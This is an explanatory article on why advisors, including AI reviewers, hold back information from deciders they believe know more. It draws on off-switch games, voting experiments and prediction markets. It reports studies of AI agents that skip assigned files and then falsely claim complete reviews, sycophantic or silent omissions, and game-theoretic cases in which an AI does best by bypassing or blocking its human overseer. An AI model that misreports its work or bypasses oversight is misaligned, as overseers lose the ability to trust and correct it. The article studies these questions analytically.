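# Withholding information from a decider believed to know more: AI advisors and human overseers

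## What does it mean to hold back because the other side knows more?

A person or an AI system holds back in this sense when it reports less than it knows because it expects the decision-maker to know more. That expectation is often correct, but holding back can still make the decision worse, because someone who knows more overall may lack a fact that the other party has. Economists have studied parts of this problem in markets and committees, psychologists in groups and workplaces, and computer scientists, more recently, in language models and in teams of people and AI.

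Suppose an engineer has to approve a code change to a program that takes card payments, and an AI reviews the change first. The AI finds that the program resends failed payments with no guard against charging twice. It leaves this out of its comments because it assumes the engineer, who runs the payment system, has already checked. The engineer remembers that the bank's server often times out after it has taken the money. She doesn't write that down because she assumes the AI, which has read every file, has already checked. She approves the change. Each concern looks minor on its own, but together they mean that customers will pay twice, and neither is in the review record.

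The engineer here is the *decider*, who makes the final choice. The AI reviewer is an *advisor*, a party that reports to the decider. A *signal* is a piece of evidence about the truth that one party holds and that is right with some probability. *Private information* is what one party knows and the other does not. In this case, the AI knows about the missing guard and the engineer knows about the slow server. *Withholding* means reporting less than one knows, by staying silent, leaving out a fact, or softening the report until it no longer alarms anyone. *Yielding* means replacing one's own answer with the other party's, so that nobody can see the original answer. The engineer would have yielded if she had meant to reject the change and approved it only because the AI raised no objection. *Pooling* means bringing all parties' private information into one decision, which would have taken two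 sentences in the payment case.

The human can also be the advisor and the AI the decider. Some companies have built pipelines in which AI agents develop software with little or no human involvement (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). A person who comments on such an agent's work is advising the AI that makes the decisions.

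Oversight of AI encourages this kind of silence because which side knows more depends on the task, and sometimes on the line of code. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in the summer of 2026. Of those who answered questions about their own use of AI in review, 79% used it to understand a change. Interviewees relied on it most in unfamiliar parts of the code, where the AI probably knows more than the reviewer. But 32% said that AI comments went wrong at least half the time because the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. One interviewee described an AI fix that solved its intended problem but damaged the way nearly everyone views their mail, which the team noticed only after the change had gone into the code.

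In the same survey, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried equally often that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. These figures fit both halves of the payment story, but neither shows the motive. An AI reviewer may leave out an issue because it never found it, and a developer may review too lightly because many other changes are waiting.

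The assumption that the other side must have checked is also unreliable, whichever side makes it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks that were well within what each model can read at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one assigned file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

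In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the rate for changes that people write. An AI reviewer that assumed a human had also checked such a change would now be wrong about one time in seven, down from more than half the time. That figure doesn't account for how carefully the human looked.

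### A worked example

Even if "must have checked" were a better guess and the decider really were the best-informed party, silence could still be a mistake. Suppose the decider, working alone, gets a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, some advisors are each right 70% of the time, and everyone wants the correct answer. If all the advisors defer, the decision is right 80% of the time.

To see what they gave up, one needs a rule for combining opinions of unequal quality. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the rule that Nitzan and Paroush proved optimal in 1982. An opinion whose holder is right with probability p gets the weight

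w = log(p / (1 − p)),

which is the log odds that the holder is right. One adds up the weights on each side and picks the heavier side. The proof assumes that the parties err independently of each other and that the two answers are equally likely at the outset. With natural logarithms the decider's opinion weighs 1.39 and each advisor's 0.85.

A single advisor therefore changes nothing. 0.85 cannot outweigh 1.39, so the decider's answer stands whatever the advisor reports. It ought to stand, too: when the two disagree, the decider is right 63% of the time. (The disagreement would still tell the decider to be less sure, which matters if there is time to look again.)

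Two advisors weigh 1.69 together, and that is enough to overturn the decider when both disagree with the decider's answer. This happens in 17% of cases. In 9.8% of all cases the advisors are right and the reversal rescues the decision; in 7.2% the decider was right and the reversal spoils it. The net gain is 2.6 points, so the decision is right 82.6% of the time. More advisors add more:

| Advisors who speak | Decision is right |
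| --- | --- |
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 82.6% |
| 3 | 84.7% |
| 4 | 86.3% |
| 5 | 88.1% |

Every advisor in the silent group was right that the decider knew more. With two advisors, each was also right that speaking up alone would change nothing if the other stayed silent. Their mistake was to infer from the decider's greater knowledge that their own signals were not worth reporting. When five advisors make this mistake, the rate of wrong decisions rises from 11.9% to 20%.

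This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If two advisors always make the same mistakes, they amount to one advisor and the figure goes back to 80%. Several copies of one AI model reading the same file are probably closer to that case than to the independent advisors in the table. The decider also has to know how accurate everyone is. Berend and Kontorovich show that when the decider can only estimate accuracies from track records, no single rule is best for every set of true accuracies.

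People do not seem to weigh advice especially well either. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from experiments in which participants made a numerical estimate, saw an advisor's estimate and could then revise their own. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advisor's estimate when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. Moving halfway would be sensible if the two estimates were independent and equally good. A decider who discounts advice in this way will lose some of its benefit even if every advisor speaks.

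### Other reasons for the same silence

An advisor may tell a knowledgeable decider less for reasons that have little to do with deference. Conflict of interest is the most troublesome of these for research because it can produce exactly the same pattern as deference. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives an example in which the truth is equally likely to be 0, ½ or 1. The decider wants to choose the number that matches the truth, but an expert who knows the truth wants the decider to choose a number ⅓ higher.

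If the decider has no other source, an expert who has seen a 0 can report it honestly, because pretending that the truth is higher would lead the decider to choose ¾, which overshoots even what the expert wants. Suppose the decider also has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The signal pulls the decider's choice back towards the truth, so the same lie usually leads to ½, close to the expert's target of ⅓. The expert now has a reason to exaggerate, so the decider can no longer trust any report and the expert ends up conveying nothing. The expert tells the better-informed decider less because of this incentive, not out of modesty, and in this example the decider is worse off with the signal than without it.

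Fear of blame is a different reason to hold back. In Davies (2022), *Why do experts give simple advice?*, an expert can add a condition to a recommendation, such as "do this if such-and-such holds". The condition helps only if the expert is competent, so stating it lets the listener find out whether the expert is. An expert with enough to lose from a damaged reputation leaves it out. The questionnaire in *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work* also separates reasons for silence, with different items for staying silent because nothing would have changed, because of feared consequences, and because speaking would have embarrassed somebody.

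When a language model holds back, the cause usually suspected is sycophancy, a trained behaviour that resembles a wish to please. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes sycophancy as a model's tendency to align its response with what a user believes, or seems to believe, even when the user is wrong, and treats a model's uncertainty about its own answer as a separate source of conformity. Holding back because the user knows more is a response to the user's knowledge rather than their opinion, but it is easy to confuse with sycophancy when a user who seems expert also states a view. Because some agreement is deserved, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) rates the validity of each claim a user makes before counting agreement with it as a fault.

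A model may also leave information out simply to be brief. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models that carry stored notes about a user from one conversation to the next. When the note recorded a preference for short answers, three of the models left out needed content, and in 78–93% of those omissions they gave no sign that anything was missing. Even irrelevant notes raised the rate of missing content in two of them, from 16% to 28% for Google's Gemini and from 9% to 14% for GLM, a model from the developer Z.ai. So if an experimenter adds the line "the user is an expert" and the answer gets shorter, the presence of an extra line may have caused the change, regardless of what the line said.

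Tailoring answers to the listener's expertise is a related but more benign practice. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) proposes that conversational systems give experts dense answers that open with the conclusion and skip the basics. This serves experts well as long as the omitted material adds nothing to what they already know. It becomes harmful withholding when the advisor, treating someone as an expert, also omits something that this particular expert doesn't know. An advisor may also leave out a fact because it fails to notice that the other party lacks it, in which case it has formed no view about who knows more.

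Human reviewers can appear to defer to an AI when they are only acting out of habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, over 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the change was specific to AI. Perhaps these reviewers came to believe that the agents knew more than they did. They may equally have been overworked, which is the explanation the paper favors, and counts of approvals and comments are not enough to distinguish the two.

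### A test for this motive

A test must vary only what the advisor believes about the decider's knowledge, keep the advisor's own knowledge fixed, and measure what it reports. If the advisor reports fewer facts when it believes the decider is well informed, that belief explains the difference. For a language model, the "belief" can simply be what its input states or implies about the user.

An experiment needs controls that rule out the rival explanations. Both parties must want the same result, because otherwise the pattern may be the one Moreno de Barreda describes. The decider should state no opinion that the advisor could flatter, and the advisor should have no reputation at stake. Each version of the prompt should contain the same amount of text and no request for a short answer. It must also be clear that the advisor had the fact. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested concealed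 gaps in their work, but they could not have withheld the contents of files they had never opened.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) comes fairly close to this design for AI advice to humans. It asked language models about quitting smoking using twelve user personas, each combining a stage of life with a level of expertise, and recorded which key facts each answer mentioned. As the test requires, the description of the user changed while the model's knowledge stayed the same. Self-described experts received fewer facts than self-described novices, and the gap was largest for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The reason is not yet known, but the paper tentatively suggests that models treat a claim of expertise as a sign that stating the basics would be condescending. That would be closer to politeness than to a judgement about what the user needs.

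*The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (Maryland Smith Research, 2019) summarises the nearest parallel among people, which is research on open secrets in the workplace. In a survey of 132 employees and their managers, and in two experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults, people were less willing to raise a problem with management when they thought that others knew about it too. The result held after the researchers controlled for whether speaking up felt safe and seemed likely to help. But the belief was about colleagues, who might have spoken up instead, and not about the managers who would decide. The research therefore supports the idea that beliefs about other people's knowledge can silence someone, but it is weaker evidence that people stay silent out of deference to a better-informed decider.

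Running the test on a human overseer takes one more precaution, because a person who yields leaves no trace of what they first thought. The experiments that Bailey and colleagues reviewed deal with this by recording the participant's estimate before showing the advice. The *weight of advice* is then

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate),

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it outright. Researchers have since used the same set-up with AI advisors, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes. Ordinary code review has no such first step. The engineer in the payment case opens the change with the AI's comments already on the page, and if she had a different answer a minute earlier, nobody wrote it down.

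## When does an advisor's silence cost nothing?

An advisor's silence does no harm if the decider would have made the same choice after hearing the advisor's report. The decider may already know everything in the report, or the report may be new but too weak to change the choice, as with the single advisor who is 70% accurate and faces a decider who is 80% accurate. Game theorists have studied both possibilities for an AI and a human who want the same result. In their simplest model, the AI has nothing worth reporting.

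### Waiting for a human who knows everything

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action whose value to a human, U, may be negative. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which has a value of zero), or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

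Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +5 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once earns 2 on average. Waiting earns 4, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. In general, the advantage of waiting over the best thing the robot could do on its own is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could fall on either side of zero. They compare the result to a standard theorem, that a rational decision-maker never loses by getting free information. Here the human's choice tells the robot whether U is positive.

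The proof holds only if the human chooses well. If the human in the example picked the wrong option a fixed share e of the time, waiting would earn 4 − 6e, so the robot would do better to act alone once the human erred more than a third of the time. A robot that was certain the action was worth +5 would lose by waiting for a human who made any mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the human is only partly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate misplaced deference with a driverless car that offers an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

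An advisor can leave a choice to someone else and still share what it knows. In this game, a robot that defers can also stay silent without withholding anything, because the human already knows everything that bears on the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that, in general, each side may know things about the world that the other doesn't.

### Redundant information

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, build that possibility into the model. Each side now gets its own observation of the situation, and neither observation need be complete. The AI's observation is *redundant* if it adds nothing about the true state once the human's observation is known:

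P(state | human's observation, AI's observation) = P(state | human's observation).

When the AI's information would add nothing to the human's, the AI can always wait for the human without loss, even if the human doesn't know what the AI saw. For example, an AI might have read a blurred scan of a contract while the human has the original. The human can't tell which words the AI could read, but none of them would add to what the original shows.

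Whether an advisor's information is redundant depends on which facts the advisor and the decider each have. A decider who is right more often than the advisor may still lack a fact the advisor has. The engineer in the payment case knew more about payments than the AI reviewer did, but nothing she knew implied that the guard against double charging was missing.

Conversely, if the human's observation is redundant, the AI never needs to wait for human approval. This assumes that the human and the AI have the same goals. If their goals differ, a human with no private information can still usefully stop the AI.

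### The file-deletion game

Most pairs fall between these extremes, with each side knowing something the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues illustrate this with a human who asks an AI to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI writes either legacy code, which runs only on 1.0, or modern code, which runs only on 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Both get zero if the code doesn't run and the following payoffs if it does.

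| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose first that the AI always waits and can't send messages. For a human on version 1.0, running unknown code yields −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it yields +2 on average, so she lets it run. The pair earns 1 on average.

The AI can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting for the human only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields +3 on version 1.0, where the human would have refused it, but −1 on version 2.0. With modern code, the human still stops the crash on version 1.0 and allows the +5 on version 2.0. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the pair can do without messages.

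If the two could share what they know, they would run the code only in the two combinations where it works, and would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2 on average.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| AI decides alone | (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2 |
| AI always waits, in silence | (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 |
| AI runs legacy code, waits with modern code | (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 |
| Both share what they know | (3 + 5)/4 = 2 |

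The human is the better decider here, since she earns twice as much alone as the AI does alone. But if the AI therefore left everything to her without comment, the pair would lose half of what it could earn. The table also shows a danger for oversight, because as long as the AI can't report, it serves the human best by bypassing her half the time.

### A better-informed human can need the report more

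Garber and colleagues show that an AI does not always have less reason to bypass a human who knows more. They use a variant with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is a 2, any code is safe. If it is a 1, she should stop the code whatever its type, because type A averages −½ and type B −1. The AI's knowledge of the type is therefore useless to her, although it isn't redundant in the formal sense. The AI can wait in silence, and the pair earns 1, the same as it would with a full report.

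Suppose the human can now see the whole version number. She wants to run type A and stop type B on version 1.0, and the opposite on version 1.1. The code type, which didn't matter before, now determines what she wants in two of the three cases. If the AI still always waits in silence, the pair earns 7/6. If the AI runs type A at once and waits only with type B, the pair earns 4/3, because the human can infer type B from the wait and safely approve it on version 1.1. With a full report, the pair would earn 5/3.

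So the human's extra knowledge raised the value of the AI's report from 0 to ½, and an AI that said less because the human had learned more would have been making a mistake. The example also shows why the AI defers less. Without a proper channel, waiting is the only message the AI can send, and waiting is informative only if the AI doesn't do it every time.

If the AI has enough possible messages to describe anything it might observe, it can tell the human exactly what it saw. The human then knows everything the AI observed, so the AI can always wait without loss. In the first file-deletion game, a one-word message is enough.

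A partial report carries no such guarantee. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the longer version with the proofs, constructs a game in which one extra message turns an AI that always waits into one that almost never does. Extra messages can't lower the best payoff the pair can reach, but they make new joint plans possible, some of which require the AI to act without asking. All these results assume that there is one round of play, that asking for human approval doesn't reduce the payoff, and that the AI and the human share a goal. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such examples arise in practice.

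In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) prove that an assistant that shares the human's goal exactly sometimes does best by blocking part of what she would otherwise see. It may do this to pass on private information, using what it blocks as a code, or to learn what she wants by watching her choose. Neither reason matters much when the two can talk. A third reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that a human who makes more mistakes when given complete information may choose better with less of it. In that case, silence helps because the human is fallible, which is nearly the opposite of staying silent because she knows best.

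### Voters who leave it to the informed

Voting theory provides a separate argument for silence, and this one does support deferring to people who know more. In 1994, almost a million people in Illinois voted for a governor but skipped a constitutional amendment printed first on the same ballot. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 1996 that such abstention can be rational even when voting takes no effort, because of what they called the *swing voter's curse*.

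Suppose three voters all want the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but one knows it and the other two have no idea. If those two abstain, the group is always right. If one of them guesses and the other abstains, the guess is wrong half the time and creates a tie. A coin toss settles half of those ties wrongly, so the group is right only 75% of the time. A vote changes the result only when it makes or breaks a tie, and an uninformed vote that does so probably cancels an informed one.

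Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, tested this on 56 Princeton students in groups of seven. Each group had to name which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each student privately drew one of eight balls, two of which had a colour that revealed the jar. About a quarter of students therefore knew the answer, the rest had learned nothing, and nobody knew which of the others were informed. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong.

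The informed students voted correctly every time. When the jars were equally likely, the uninformed abstained 91% of the time, close to the 100% predicted by theory. Because a few voted anyway, groups with exactly one informed member were right only 87.5% of the time instead of always. When one jar had a 5/9 chance, abstention fell to 73%, although in theory the uninformed should have ignored this slight hint. Groups with one informed member were then right 75% of the time.

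The experimenters also added computer votes that always went to the first jar. Uninformed students should now sometimes vote for the second jar to cancel these votes and leave the decision to the informed. With four computer votes and equally likely jars, they should in theory do this 76% of the time, and they did it 77% of the time. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), the published version, concludes that voters correct for the curse, though not completely. *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (2008) reports that the main findings held in groups three times as large.

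If anything, these students abstained slightly too little. But the uninformed students had no evidence to contribute, whereas most advisors have some, even if it is weaker than the decider's.

### Abstaining too much

In *Let the Experts Decide?* (Morton and Tyran, 2008), 141 participants in Copenhagen voted in committees of three on which of two boxes held a prize. Each member received a private hint and knew how reliable everyone's hints were. Some committees did better if only the experts, who had the more reliable hints, voted, and others did better if everyone did.

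| Reliability of the three hints | Right if only experts vote | Right if all vote | Less informed members who abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, 65%, 65% | 90% | 83% | 92% |
| 83%, 79%, 79% | 83% | 90% | 42% |
| 83%, 83%, 79% | 83% | 91% | 32% |

People abstained when they should have, but many also did so when it would have been better to vote. Members with 79% hints abstained 6% of the time when all three members had 79% hints, but 42% of the time when one other member had an 83% hint. Everyone wanted the same outcome, and the groups were anonymous, so nobody's reputation was at stake. The difference is therefore fairly direct evidence that people hold back because someone else knows more, at least when they are voting together. Practice may explain some of it, because the committees where everyone had 79% hints came last in their sessions. But abstention was only 7% in the committees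 where everyone had 65% hints, which came first in theirs.

In the second committee in the table, a member who expects the other 79% member to abstain does best to abstain too, since a lone vote against the expert could only force a tie. Both members can therefore be right to abstain, even though the group loses seven points when they both do.

This excuse is weaker in the third committee, where the two experts voted about 98% of the time. The third vote changes nothing when the experts agree, but when they split, which happens in 28% of cases, it replaces a coin toss with an answer that is right 79% of the time. Nearly a third of the less informed members still left the decision to the experts.

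Delegating a vote to an expert goes further than abstaining, because the expert's opinion then counts twice. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, compared delegating with abstaining in online sessions with 300 participants. Experts had signals that were right 70% of the time, and everyone else's accuracy was between 50% and 70%. A group of five with one expert is right 71.7% of the time if everyone votes and 70% if all the non-experts delegate to the expert. It does best, at 73.1%, if only the roughly one-fifth of non-experts with accuracy below about 54% delegate.

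Participants delegated between two and three and a half times as often as they should have, but abstained at about the right rate. The effects on group accuracy were too small to be statistically significant in the raw results, so Mooers and colleagues resampled their data to simulate many more elections. Universal voting was right more than two thirds of the time when it disagreed with delegation, but only slightly more than a third of the time when it disagreed with abstention.

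Mooers and colleagues suggest that someone whose signal is 55% accurate, and who sees that the expert's is 70% accurate, naturally compares the two numbers and delegates. That would be correct if they were the only two people in the group, but when many people delegate at once, the group loses all their separate signals. The visible numbers can't fully explain the preference for delegation, though, because delegation was again much more common than abstention in a second experiment, where participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and had only a vague sense of their own accuracy or anyone else's. Delegation can still help when people use it sparingly. Mooers and colleagues prove that some pattern of delegation always beats universal voting in their model, and *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023) finds that it can also beat majority voting with abstention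 in elections of any size.

### A vote has a fixed weight and a report does not

Each voter in these experiments held one indivisible vote. In the committee with one 90% hint and two 65% hints, the log-odds rule gives the expert a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.62, a little over a quarter as much. But the others could only cast a vote equal to the expert's or abstain, and abstaining was the better choice.

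An advisor who reports "I think it's the red box, and I'm right about 65% of the time" doesn't face that choice. A decider who heard all three members of each committee and weighted them by the log-odds rule would be right 90% of the time in the first two committees and 91% in the third. Each result matches the higher of the two figures in its row of the table. The weaker reports change nothing in the first committee and add seven or eight percentage points in the other two. The advisors also don't have to guess what the others will do; having to guess made silence reasonable in the second committee.

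The argument for abstaining therefore doesn't apply when an advisor says how strong its evidence is, unless the decider ignores that information. Suppose a software team blocks any change that an AI reviewer objects to. A faint doubt then counts as much as a proven fault, so the AI has the same reason as a voter to withhold faint doubts. The experiments that Bailey and colleagues pooled suggest that people don't treat advice this crudely and tend, if anything, to give it too little weight. Such deciders are unlikely to let a weak report outweigh their own better evidence.

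A report can also fail because the decider doesn't treat it as evidence. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models this case. It builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), which extends the off-switch game to repeated choices between acting and asking. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing and that the load will probably fall. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. To her, a safe retrieval is worth 430 on average and a hazardous one −840, so she expects a gain of 49 and is willing to let the robot proceed. Asking her carries a penalty of 100.

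If the operator will decide on her prior estimate whether or not the robot asks, a request would cost 100 and change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask and the load falls. The robot knows more about the shelf than she does. It stays silent because it expects her to rely on what she already believes, not because it is deferring to greater knowledge. An observer who saw only that the robot gave no warning couldn't tell which motive it had.

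The loss disappears if the operator and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then stops the retrieval as soon as the request arrives, and her original 30% no longer matters. The robot still has to decide whether interrupting her is worthwhile, because it doesn't know how much she minds a fallen load. Asking loses 100 but saves 840 if she would want the robot to stop, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is more than 12%.

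## Do bets draw out what the less informed know?

Members of a voting group win or lose together, so nobody earns extra by contributing a weak signal. A prediction market pays each person separately for what they add. Participants bet on a future event, and the price serves as a forecast. For example, a company can let its staff trade a security that pays $1 if a product launches on time. A price of 70 cents means the traders collectively put the chance at about 70%.

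An ordinary market gives the less informed a reason to stay out. Someone offering to sell at 70 cents may know that the launch is going badly, so the offer itself should make a buyer warier. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that if all traders are rational, start from the same beliefs and can win only what others lose, they will not trade, however much their information differs. A sponsor can give them a reason to trade by putting up money for them to win. Chen, Reeves and colleagues analyse two formulas for paying out that money in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, and a less informed trader should behave very differently under one than under the other.

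### Paying for the improvement in a forecast

The economist Robin Hanson, one of the paper's co-authors, invented the *market scoring rule*. It builds on a *proper scoring rule*, which scores a probability forecast once the outcome is known and gives forecasters the highest expected score when they state what they really believe. The logarithmic version scores a forecast as b log(r), where r is the probability it gave the actual outcome and b is an amount of money the sponsor chooses.

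The market displays a single forecast, which any trader may change. A trader who changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one:

b log(r_new) − b log(r_old).

Suppose b is $100, the forecast of an on-time launch stands at 50%, and a trader called Alice believes the true chance is 70%.

| Alice changes the forecast to | If the launch is on time | If it is late | Average, by Alice's belief |
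| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | +$18.23 | −$22.31 | +$6.07 |
| 70% | +$33.65 | −$51.08 | +$8.23 |
| 80% | +$47.00 | −$91.63 | +$5.41 |
| 90% | +$58.78 | −$160.94 | −$7.14 |

Alice does best by reporting exactly what she believes. No matter how many people trade, the sponsor can lose at most b log n on a question with n possible outcomes, which is $69 here.

Later trades don't appear in the formula. If the next trader already knows when the product will launch and changes the forecast to 100% or 0%, Alice still gains $33.65 or loses $51.08. A trader with only one turn therefore has no reason to withhold information, even if the next trader already knows the outcome.

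### When a better-informed trader comes next

David Pennock, another co-author, designed the *dynamic parimutuel market*, which resembles a racetrack betting pool. Everyone who backed the right outcome shares all the money, but the price of a share rises as people buy it. In the version that Chen and colleagues study, if there are q_Y "yes" shares and q_N "no" shares, the pool contains √(q_Y² + q_N²) dollars and the market's probability of "yes" is

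π = q_Y² / (q_Y² + q_N²).

The next "yes" share costs √π dollars. If "yes" is right, each "yes" share receives an equal part of the pool, which is 1/√π dollars at the closing value of π.

Alice's payout thus depends on what others do after she bets. A later trader who knows that "yes" is right will buy more "yes" shares, which raises the closing probability and lowers the payout on each share. If "yes" is wrong, Alice's shares are worthless whatever the later trader does, so a well-informed successor reduces her winnings but not her losses.

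Chen and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which Alice trades before an Oracle who knows the outcome. The market opens at 50% with one share on each side, and Alice believes "yes" has probability p, which is above ½. If "yes" is right, the Oracle will buy so many "yes" shares that the closing probability approaches 100% and each share pays $1. A "yes" share is therefore worth p dollars to Alice on average. She buys until the price, which is the square root of the market's probability, reaches p, and this moves the market's probability to p².

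The first share, however, already costs √½ dollars, or about 71 cents. If Alice is less than 70.7% sure, it isn't worth the price and she buys nothing. In general she moves the market to

max(p², ½).

At 70% confidence, her first share would return 99 cents on average if nobody bet after her, but it returns only 70 cents when the Oracle does. Chen and colleagues call her response *strategic reticence*, a term that covers delaying a bet, staying out of the market and moving the price only part of the way.

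Alice would show some of this caution even without the Oracle. Chen and colleagues assume that she would move the market all the way to p if she were the only trader, but their payoff formula implies a smaller move, because each share she buys also lowers the payout on those she already holds. She profits most when the market's odds equal her own odds raised to the power ⅔. The table compares the two cases.

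| Alice's belief | Market probability if nobody follows | Market probability if the Oracle follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 57% | 50% |
| 70% | 64% | 50% |
| 80% | 72% | 64% |
| 90% | 81% | 81% |

The Oracle stops a trader who is 60% or 70% sure from betting but makes almost no difference to one who is 90% sure. Shading a bet also hides less information than staying out. Anyone who knows the rule and sees the market move to 64% can take the square root and recover Alice's 80%. If the market stays at 50%, they can infer only that she puts the chance of "yes" between 29% and 71%, since the same reasoning applies to bets on "no".

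The final price is still accurate in this model because the Oracle corrects it, but anyone who has to act before the Oracle arrives is harmed. The harm is worse if Alice was wrong to expect an Oracle, because the price then stays at 50% and her evidence never comes out. The AI reviewer in the payment case made the same kind of mistake about the engineer.

Only an exceptionally well-informed successor has this effect. Suppose Bob replaces the Oracle. He has a signal that is right 80% of the time, and he moves the market to the price that signal alone implies. A "yes" share bought at the opening price then pays $1.34 on average when "yes" is right, so Alice buys at least a little if she is more than 53% sure of "yes". The threshold rises to 59% if Bob's signal is right 95% of the time and to 65% if it is right 99% of the time. Even under this rule, an advisor who expects the decider to be somewhat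 better informed would usually have reason to say something.

If Alice is 70% confident and the Oracle moves after her, she reports 70% under the logarithmic scoring rule but nothing in the parimutuel market. The difference comes only from the payment rule, since her belief and the Oracle are the same in both cases.

### When traders can bet more than once

Under the scoring rule, a trader with several turns may be tempted to withhold information or mislead others at first, then profit by correcting the forecast later. Whether this works depends on how her information relates to theirs.

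Suppose Alice's signal is right 70% of the time and Bob's is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Alice can bet before Bob and again after him. If she reports honestly at once, she expects to earn $8.23, as in the table above. If she waits, Bob's bet moves the forecast to 80% or 20%, and she then expects to earn only $5.32 by adjusting it for her own signal, because her signal adds less to a forecast that already includes his.

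Chen and colleagues prove that traders never gain by waiting when signals are independent given the truth. The loss from waiting equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, here Alice's expectations about Bob's signal and those of someone who hasn't seen her signal. They extend the proof to any finite number of traders and turns, and find an equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly at the first opportunity. The better informed Bob is, the less Alice can add after him. If he were the Oracle, she would earn nothing by waiting, so a less informed trader has good reason to report early.

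The result changes when the facts matter mainly in combination. Chen and colleagues show this with a game. Alice and Bob each privately see one of two coin tosses, and the market forecasts whether both coins came up heads. Alice bets, then Bob, then Alice again. Suppose the coins are fair, the opening forecast is 25% and b = $100. If Alice bets honestly, she first moves the forecast to 50% if she saw heads and to zero if she saw tails.

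Now suppose Alice has tails but bets as if she had heads, and Bob trusts her. The false bet costs her $41. But if Bob has heads, he moves the forecast to 100%, and Alice can move it back to zero on her last turn. The logarithmic rule pays an unlimited amount for correcting a forecast that was certain and wrong, and Bob bears the loss. Honest betting therefore can't be an equilibrium.

Bob should be more suspicious than that. Chen and colleagues solve a restricted version in which Alice's first bet must either be honest or match the bet she would make with heads. With fair coins, she bluffs one third of the time when she has tails, and if Bob has heads, he raises the forecast only to 75% after seeing that bet. When Alice has tails, she then earns $28.77 on average whether she bluffs or bets honestly.

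Alice can also earn more in this game by staying silent. If she skips her first turn and Bob infers nothing from it, she averages $34.66 whether her coin landed heads or tails. Betting honestly at once would have earned her $14.38 with heads or $28.77 with tails. She gains by seeing Bob's coin first, because her own is worth more once she knows his. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) identifies this complementarity as the reason bluffing is profitable. *Substitutes* are, roughly, signals that lose value as other signals are revealed. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that when signals are sufficiently strong substitutes, traders reveal what they know as soon as they can in every equilibrium, whatever the order of trading.

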